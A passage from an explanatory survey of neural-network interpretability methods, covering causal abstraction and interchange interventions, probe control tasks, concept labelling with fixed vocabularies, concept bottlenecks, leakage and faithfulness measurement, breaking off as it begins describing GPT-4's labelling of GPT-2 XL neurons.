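The most demanding claim is that the translated steps match the steps of the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls a mapping consistent if the network and the translated algorithm agree at each step. Suppose two neurons receive the numbers *x* and *y*, and one computes max(0, *x* − *y*) while the other computes max(0, *y* − *x*). The translation is "same" if the two neurons have equal values and "different" if they do not. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons have the values 2 and 0, which translate as "different", and a person comparing 3 with 1 would also answer "different". For 3 and 3, both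 neurons are at 0, which translates as "same". The translation agrees with a direct comparison of the inputs for every pair of numbers. Neither neuron could be labeled "same" by itself, since the first is also at 0 when *x* is smaller than *y*, and the second when *x* is larger.

A translation must preserve much more than the model's final answers. In some concept-based methods, "faithfulness" means how often a simpler stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original, which doesn't test the steps between input and output.

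### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a chain of translated steps in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably identify the state as Texas, then recall its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

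To find out, the researchers trained a replacement model, in which 30 million sparsely active features stand in for the neurons of the feedforward layers. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activated it, and grouped related features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they traced which groups strengthened which others on this prompt. The "Dallas" group strengthened "Texas", and "Texas" together with the "capital" groups strengthened "say Austin". The model also used shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step path.

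All this describes the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. The researchers therefore intervened on the original model after finalizing their labels and groups.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
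| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a second prompt, which asked about Oakland instead of Dallas. The swap is a loose version of an interchange intervention, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input (the Oakland prompt) and record the part of its activations that supposedly represents some variable (the state).
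2. Run it on a base input (the Dallas prompt), but overwrite that part with the recorded values.
3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. With California in place of Texas, "find the state, then find its capital" gives Sacramento.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs match. Lindsey and colleagues turned one group of features down and another up by amounts they chose, rather than copying exact values. Swaps in which the new place was not a US state needed a stronger intervention.

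Interchange interventions are a way of testing for causal abstraction. An algorithm *A* is a causal abstraction of a network *N* if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(*N*ᵢ)) = Run(*A*_ω(*i*)),

where *i* is an intervention on the network, τ translates the network's states and ω translates interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not determine where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns every variable its own block of the network's coordinates, with no overlap.

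The answer "Sacramento" does not by itself show that the features represent a state, because overwriting the model's final answer with the one from the Oakland prompt would also produce it. The suppression results help to rule out this explanation, since "Texas" depends on "Dallas" but hardly at all on "capital". A stricter test would put the "California" features into a prompt with a different question, such as the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent the state, the answer should be Los Angeles.

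The procedure also guaranteed some of the agreement between the interventions and the traced graph, because it fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer cannot contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment is good evidence that the model used a Texas step for this prompt, but not that it answers every such question this way.

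### Control tasks for probes

All of these tests require a mapping from activations to concepts, which researchers often train. The more powerful the mapping, the greater the risk that it computes the concepts itself and people wrongly attribute that computation to the network.

Researchers first ran into this problem with probes. A probe that predicts parts of speech from activations with high accuracy may be reading them from the activations, or it may have learned which words are usually nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorizing words. They used ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared,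 so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows selectivity in percentage points for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
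| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform nearly identically on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

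Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks, since the score on random tags depends partly on the activations and not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 74% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Barez and colleagues therefore treat high selectivity as good evidence that the activations encode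 the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to whatever a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

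### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions test whether the network uses the information, which probes cannot do, but they also need a mapping between concepts and parts of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, the correct answer for a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces is "yes". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any sets of neurons, but found them after rotating the axes of a layer. The method they used, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation until interchange interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

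A rotation is a linear mapping, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
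- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that every input has its own activation, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the input and look up the value of any variable in any algorithm. Each output can also be produced by some activation, so the mapping can send every swapped value to one that gives the required answer. In the Dallas case, an algorithm that went from the city to its postcode and from the postcode to the capital would pass as easily as one that went through Texas.

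Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second or third fails in some settings. Their experiments went further than the theorem by dropping the last assumption. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models whose parameters were still random. These models could not do the task, so the mapping must have been doing it.

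More powerful mappings did not always work in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable stayed at about 50% under every mapping tested. Sutter and colleagues think a larger mapping would have succeeded.

A linear mapping may miss whatever the network represents non-linearly, while an unrestricted one can find anything. One option is to keep mappings linear because the evidence favours it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear mapping, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task, which is how a good test should behave. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear mapping may learn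 part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity here but admit they cannot justify it formally.

Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, not that training will find one that generalizes. The non-linear mapping did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out sample is too easy a test.

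Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation supports predictions about new cases. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows how one could in principle control the network, and that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, the method should also work for arrows pointing up and down. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works won't support such predictions. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as prices given in another currency.

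This doesn't tell us which mappings to allow, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between systems and tasks. Non-linear mappings are still used, as in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one with interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues' result is no reason to abandon them, but a high score from such a mapping means little until the mapping also scores well on inputs unlike those used in training.

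### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit even a simple mapping. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

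The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and 85 parts of it computed the function perfectly by themselves. Each part had about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons with logical operations, or some 45,500 in all. A search in the other direction started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where interchange interventions matched one of them perfectly, with some for each algorithm. The mappings only sorted neurons' values into 0s and 1s, so the multiple matches were not the result of overly powerful mappings.

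Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has exhaustively searched a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller there, but they think anyone who believes it is should show why.

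Several explanations can fit the same network, and whether this matters depends on what the translation is for. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation. The ambiguity is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know what a neuron represents, because it may represent "both inputs are 1" under one explanation and "only the first input is 1" under another. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter criteria, such as justifying every part of the network that an explanation leaves out, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

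## Translating into a fixed list of named concepts

One way to translate a learned feature is to pick the best match from a list of words written in advance. Every label is then readable, and a computer can score the fit without human judgment. But a feature that matches nothing on the list either goes unlabeled or gets the nearest available name. Researchers have used fixed lists both to label individual features and to rewrite whole activations as mixtures of named concepts.

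### Matching one feature at a time

In the image classifiers of the 2010s, a neuron usually scanned every region of a picture and produced a map with one value per region. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to label neurons automatically. They assembled pictures labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with some 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The method has three steps:

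1. Record the neuron's map for every picture, and set a threshold that it exceeds in only 0.5% of places.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture, and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
3. For every concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either.

Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 300, and 120 pixels are in both groups. Then 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 pixels are in at least one group, and the score is 120/380 = 0.32. The actual score uses pixel totals from the whole collection. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If only 20 pixels were shared, the score would be 20/480 = 0.042, so "lamp" would pass even though nine-tenths of the active pixels lie outside any lamp. Bau and colleagues found that changing the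 threshold changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked against each other.

People accepted 71% of the labels for interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures. In the same experiments, single neurons in this network matched concepts much better than arbitrary directions did. After a random rotation of the last convolutional layer's 256 neurons, the rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, although a network adjusted for the rotation would classify pictures exactly as before.

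The fixed list can come from a method's users instead of the researchers who built it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) let users define a concept by collecting pictures of it. To define "striped", a user gathers striped pictures and trains a linear probe to distinguish them from random ones. The probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is called a concept activation vector.

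Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a small step in the direction of a concept such as "striped" would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". The gradient **g** lists how fast the zebra score rises as each coordinate of the activation increases, and **c** is the concept vector. The sensitivity is **g** · **c**. If a picture has **g** = (2, −1) and **c** = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.8 if 80 out of 100 are positive.

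Even a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore trained many vectors for each concept, with different random pictures each time, and rejected the concept unless its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This test guards against noise but not against badly chosen examples. If all the striped pictures were taken outdoors, the vector may partly mean "outdoors". A tiny positive sensitivity also raises the score as much as a large one.

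Both methods need people to label or collect pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made much of this work unnecessary. It has an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) takes any set of unlabelled pictures and records how strongly a neuron responds to each one. It also uses CLIP to score how similar each picture is to each word on a list, then labels the neuron with the word whose scores most closely match the neuron's responses across the pictures.

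Text2Concept, by Moayeri and colleagues (2023), uses CLIP to find directions instead. It fits a linear map from another vision network's activations to CLIP's embeddings. The text embedding of "striped" can then serve as a concept activation vector, with no need for pictures of stripes. With both shortcuts, CLIP's mistakes carry over into the labels. If CLIP rates every beach photograph as similar to "holiday", a neuron for sand may get that label.

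### Rewriting a whole activation

Labelling features one by one does not show how much of an activation the labels cover. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rewrote CLIP's entire embedding of a picture as a weighted sum of text embeddings. Their vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of captions, minus near-duplicates. They required most weights to be zero and recommended 10 to 30 concepts per picture. They also ruled out negative weights, since it's unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

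Let **z** be the picture's embedding, **C** the matrix of concept embeddings and **w** the weights. SpLiCE looks for the **w** with the fewest non-zero entries that keeps the cosine similarity between **z** and **Cw** at or above 1 − ε, for a small tolerance ε. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the list has three words: "dog" = (1, 0), "beach" = (0, 1) and "holiday" = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

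| Translation | Rebuilt embedding | Cosine similarity | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 holiday | (0.58, 0.77) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 dog + 0.6 beach | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.40 |
| 0.35 dog + 0.75 holiday | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.10 |

With ε = 0.05, the sparsest translation is "holiday" alone, which leaves out the dog. With ε = 0.01, one word is not enough, but either "dog" and "holiday" or "dog" and "beach" rebuilds the embedding exactly. Finding the fewest non-zero weights is too slow with 15,000 concepts, so in practice the software penalizes the sum of the weights instead, which here favours "dog" and "holiday". If "holiday" were not on the list, the translation would be "dog" and "beach", so a translation can depend on which other words are available.

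Bhalla and colleagues set out four conditions under which such a decomposition exists. Each picture or text must involve only a few concepts, CLIP must represent these concepts and nothing else, it must combine them linearly, and a picture must get the same embedding as a text with the same content. They do not claim the conditions hold exactly. The fourth fails because CLIP puts pictures and texts in separate regions of its space, so SpLiCE first subtracts each group's average embedding.

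They tested the third condition by pasting two photographs onto one canvas. If CLIP averaged the two photographs' embeddings, each would have a weight of 0.5 in the canvas's embedding. The best-fitting weights for ImageNet photographs were 0.48 and 0.45, but the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real embedding, so simple addition is a fair approximation that leaves out a good deal.

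The omissions matter when the translation replaces the original. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) compares SpLiCE with a new method, GRACE. SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each picture, whereas GRACE trains one network to assign the weights for every picture. GRACE is also designed to preserve how similar pictures are to one another, rather than rebuild each embedding exactly. The table shows results on ImageNet, where "agreement" is the share of pictures for which the rebuilt embedding gives the same answer as the original.

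| Embedding | Correct answers | Agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% |

The two methods used different word lists, which may account for part of the gap between them. Even the better method changed about four answers in ten, yet its weights captured much of what people notice. When Peirone and colleagues compared videos by GRACE weights, the results correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.56, against 0.52 for the standard comparison with the original model.

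Some of the words are surprising. The strongest GRACE concept for pictures of rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g", from a brand of watch, appeared for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues discuss these as biases. CLIP may associate rickshaws with Tokyo, or the list may have lacked a better word for what CLIP represents. The weights look the same in either case, so finding out would require intervening on the model.

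Fixed lists also exist for language models. *Lingtai* (2026) builds one by extracting common terms from texts in a field, grouping them into named concepts and running each name through the model. The activation at the name's last token becomes that concept's reference point. This method produced 161 reference points for programming and 1,552 for mathematics. The paper treats them as a coordinate system for measurement and explicitly not as evidence that the model has a separate feature for each name. Most of the raw activity was common to the whole set, so a high reading for one concept means little until one subtracts the shared part.

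### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make each decision using only named concepts, so the translation can't misreport what the decision was based on. To identify a bird, for example, the network first predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a list, such as "has a red breast" or "has a hooked beak". A simple classifier then identifies the bird from the scores alone. A user who sees a wrong score can correct it and watch the answer change. Training the original models requires pictures with concept labels, but later versions get the concepts from a language model and the scores from CLIP.

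Post-hoc concept bottlenecks, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022), adapt an existing network by measuring its activation along a list of concept directions and training a new linear classifier on these measurements. The resulting explanation applies to the new classifier. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object that this classifier is no longer the model people use.

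When the list misses something useful, accuracy falls. A common remedy is to add a residual, a second path that carries whatever the named concepts leave out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into a language model. Just before predicting the next token, the model splits its activation into known concepts, a much larger number of unknown concepts and a residual. Because the three parts add up exactly to the activation, one can calculate how much of each prediction came from the named concepts, and so see when they explain little of it.

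### Translations that lose nothing

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained a translator that can run in both directions, so no information is lost. It turns an activation into groups of numbers, called factors, whose total length is the same as the activation's. One factor might hold the shape of a digit and another its colour, while a residual factor holds everything else.

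The translator learns from pairs of pictures that share a concept. For two pictures of a 7 in different colours, training pushes their digit factors to be similar and all their other factors to look unrelated. Since the translation is reversible, one can translate the activation of a red 7 into factors, replace its colour factor with the one from a green 3, translate back and continue running the original network. If that network is an autoencoder for pictures, it should output a green 7.

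Before training, Esser and colleagues estimated how many numbers each concept needs from how strongly the activations of paired pictures correlate. In an autoencoder with 64-number activations, they assigned 12 numbers to the digit and 19 to the colour, leaving 33 for the residual. In a classifier that only had to recognize digits, they assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour. This makes sense because an autoencoder has to reproduce the colour, while the classifier can ignore it.

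A reversible translation is always complete, but it isn't necessarily readable. Without pairs, the factors have no names, so a person has to vary each one and describe what changes. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear mappings like the translator can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. A successful swap therefore shows that colour can be controlled through the translator, but not that the network itself keeps colour separate.

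### Vocabularies that the user supplies

If the reader chooses the list, the words will at least be familiar. Esser and colleagues let a user define a concept with two sketches, for example of a rounder and a less round object, from which their software generates training pictures. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, used only the user's own concepts to explain the behavior of agents that plan sequences of actions, in settings such as the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The user supplies examples of game states in which each concept is true or false, and a classifier learns from them to recognize the concept.

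The user then asks why the agent did not take some other action. If that action would have failed, the system looks for a missing condition. It assumes an action succeeds only when all its conditions are met, so the missing condition must be true in every state where the action worked and false in the state the user asked about. Suppose a user has supplied three concepts and asks why the agent did not move left. The values below are invented.

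| Concept | State in question | First success | Second success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | true | true | true |
| Holding the key | false | true | false |
| No skull on the left | false | true | true |

"On the ground" was true when the move failed, so its absence can't have caused the failure. The second success rules out "holding the key". Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the system lists it as a requirement for moving left. If the user had never supplied a concept for skulls, no candidates would remain after the second success. That would show that the vocabulary was too small, and the system could then prompt the user for more concepts.

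This check can miss a gap. After only the first success, "holding the key" would still have looked like an adequate explanation, so the system needs enough varied states to rule out concepts that merely happen to fit. Its classifiers also make mistakes, so the system attaches a confidence to each explanation. The explanation describes the task's rules as the agent's model captures them, but doesn't identify which activations, if any, represent the skull.

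### When the list is incomplete

For a classifier, one can estimate how much a list misses by trying to do the network's job from the concepts alone. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper led by Yeh, proposed a completeness score for this. A helper network is trained to turn the concept scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. If *A*ₘ is the original network's accuracy, *A*꜀ the accuracy from the concepts and *A*ᵣ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

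η = (*A*꜀ − *A*ᵣ) / (*A*ₘ − *A*ᵣ).

With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 10%, the score is 60/80 = 0.75.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that when there is one yes-or-no concept and the network gives a yes-or-no answer, the main term is the highest accuracy achievable by guessing the network's answer from the concept alone. Calculating this doesn't require a helper network. Suppose a network labels pictures "wolf" or "dog", 40% of the pictures contain snow, and the network answers "wolf" for 90% of these but for only 30% of the rest. The best strategy is to guess "wolf" when there is snow and "dog" when there isn't, which is right for 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 78% of pictures.

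The 2019 paper also uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the credit for completeness among the concepts. Suppose "fur" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "ears" alone 0.4, and both together 0.6. Fur adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after ears, so its share is the average, 0.35. Ears add 0.4 or 0.1, which averages to 0.25. The shares add up to 0.6, the completeness of both together. This method divides the overlap evenly between the two concepts, even if the network relies only on fur.

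One can also test completeness in the other direction, by checking whether an automatically learned dictionary contains a reference set of human concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that concept bottlenecks and SAEs both describe activations as sums of directions with non-negative weights. The set of all such sums is a cone. With the earlier directions for French, **v** = (0.6, 0.8), and legal, **w** = (0.8, −0.6), the cone contains (1, 0), which is 0.6**v** + 0.8**w**, but not (0, 1), which is 0.8**v** − 0.6**w** and needs a negative weight.

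Rocchi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the bottleneck's concept directions (by squared length) that a sparse combination of SAE entries can rebuild. They also measured how well a linear formula could predict the bottleneck's concept scores from the SAE's, where 1 is perfect. As a check, they repeated both measurements with an untrained SAE whose entries were random. These are the results for a vision transformer on ImageNet:

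| Dictionary | Coverage | Prediction of concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Random SAE | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The random dictionary looks far better on coverage alone, because its directions are spread so widely that some combination of them comes close to almost any target. The trained SAE predicts the concept scores much better, but its entries seldom match the named concepts one for one. Rocchi and colleagues stress that the human concepts are also only a partial reference, because people chose them and may have chosen badly.

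### When scores carry more than their names

The opposite failure, called leakage, occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not convey, and a classifier learns to use it. Suppose a bottleneck has to tell eagles from sparrows using only the concept "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept should not help. But if the network gives eagles a score of 0.99 and sparrows 0.95, the classifier can separate them perfectly with a cut-off at 0.97, even though a person would read both scores as "yes".

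Training can encourage this code. Under the usual penalty for a wrong probability, a score of 0.99 gives a penalty of −ln 0.99 = 0.01, and a score of 0.95 gives 0.05. If half the pictures show sparrows, the code raises the average penalty on the concept by 0.02, but the penalty on the species can fall from 0.69, the penalty for guessing, to nearly zero. Unless the engineers weight the concept penalty very heavily, training both parts of the network together favours the code.

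*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage with a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures showed only other digits, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The classifier still did clearly better than chance, because the network's scores for the two concepts varied with the digit.

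Leakage can occur even when the scores are not trained. If an activation has 512 numbers, its readings along any 512 linearly independent directions determine it completely. A linear classifier could then do as well with readings for 512 irrelevant words as with the activation itself. High accuracy from a long list of raw readings is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before classification removes most of the hidden information, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the classifier relied on it. Forcing most scores to zero also helps, but less reliably. Peirone and colleagues trained sparse classifiers to recognize the main activity in a video from its concept weights. With SpLiCE's weights, the classifiers reached a mean average precision of 86% but used about 633 concepts. With GRACE's, they reached 73% and used about 28. A pattern spread over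 hundreds of words is hard to explain by what the words mean, so some of SpLiCE's advantage may come from leakage. GRACE's weights can also leak information, because a trained network adjusts each one using the whole embedding.

### Faithfulness that comes from the measurement

Many methods find concepts automatically and report how faithful those concepts are to the network. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that much of this reported faithfulness comes from how researchers measure it. An explanation consists of concept directions and a score for each concept's importance to each class. Researchers test it with a surrogate, a procedure that predicts the network's output from the explanation. A powerful surrogate can predict the output accurately through its own computation even if the explanation is unfaithful, a problem shared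 by overly powerful probes.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the surrogates on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. For the perfect explanation, they used the network's own last layer, which is a set of directions and importance weights. They then replaced the weights with random numbers, and then the directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. The table shows how often each surrogate picked the same class as the network, a ResNet-50 trained to recognize 101 kinds of object.

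| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helper network (from the 2019 completeness paper) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Rebuild the activation, then run the original layer | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Weighted sum of concept scores (Kumar and Ahuja) | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The helper network, with a million adjustable values, did best on random concepts. The second surrogate does not use the importances, so it could not show that they were wrong. Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results, which is roughly what a person reading the explanation would do.

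Even that surrogate picked the right class 97.5% of the time with random importances. Because checking only the top class hid nearly all of the damage, they also compared the full set of class probabilities. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It rose from 0 to 0.86 when the importances became random.

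They then tested seven published methods, allowing five concepts per class. SAEs did best, with an error of 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. A method called ICE matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.63. Using more concepts helped some methods, though the gains soon levelled off. Other methods barely improved or got worse.

The test may be too strict for the methods that compute importance by measuring how sensitive the output is to a concept. Those numbers weren't designed to be weights in a sum, so part of the error may come from a mismatch with the surrogate. But if the numbers can't be added up, readers need another way to use them, and the methods' own surrogates don't provide one. A more serious limitation is that the test applies only to the last layer, where the rest of the network is a weighted sum. It also doesn't check whether any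 concept has the right name.

Another common test is to delete the most important concepts and measure how far the network's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja consider this unreliable too. Setting a concept's score to zero may not remove the concept, or may disturb others. It can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, which makes the network's behaviour unpredictable.

Akash and colleagues' Language-Anchored Decomposition is meant to produce named and faithful concepts without changing the classifier. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The software makes a copy of the picture for each point on a grid, with a small red circle drawn at that point, and uses CLIP to rate how well each copy matches each description. The ratings form one map per concept. Similar methods usually learn both the maps and the directions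 that together rebuild the classifier's activations. Language-Anchored Decomposition keeps CLIP's maps fixed and learns only the directions, so every direction has a name from the start. For a new picture, it computes the concept scores from the classifier's activations.

Across 500 ImageNet classes, activations rebuilt from the named concepts always led to the same answer as the originals. This test is fairly easy, because the method fits a separate dictionary to each class, and even a rough reconstruction of a cat's activation is likely to be classified as a cat. All the rival methods scored at least 97.6%. On the deletion test, where higher is better, the method scored 0.902, against 0.939 for FACE, the best method without named concepts. It did better than FACE on photographs of the retina (0.954 against 0.863), where signs of disease are small and localized.

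When Akash and colleagues let the software learn the maps instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 and the answers stayed the same. They conclude that language guides the method towards directions the classifier uses. The difference is large, but the deletion test is the only evidence. FACE's score also shows that good directions don't require names. Repeating the experiment with maps for irrelevant words would show whether the meanings of the words matter, or only the fact that the maps are fixed. A language model given only the name of a class is also unlikely to propose an accidental clue that the classifier has learned to use, such as a photographer's watermark.

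*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a surrogate by making the concepts part of the network. It inserts an SAE with 8,192 or 16,384 entries into an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. The classifier is a B-cos network, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, without adding constants. For any one picture, the later layers are therefore equivalent to a single matrix, and the score for each class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, for example, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The method reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

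An exact sum doesn't show what would happen without a concept, because removing the concept would also change the matrix. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the effect of removal separately by deleting concepts in order of their contribution. The class score fell faster than when they deleted concepts in the order given by other measures of importance. In a study with 38 volunteers, people found the concepts much easier to interpret than the network's original neurons.

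The SAE's entries have no names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried using CLIP-Dissect to name six from a picture of basketball that the network had mistaken for volleyball. They kept the best of the top three words for each. The concepts they describe as a ball and a jersey became "balls" and "jerseys". But the one they describe as a person with a shirt became "rugby", and the one for limbs became "flexible", even though the network's arithmetic was equally exact for all four.

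## Describing a feature in a sentence

Labels don't have to come from a list, because a language model can write a new sentence for each feature. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The method has four steps:

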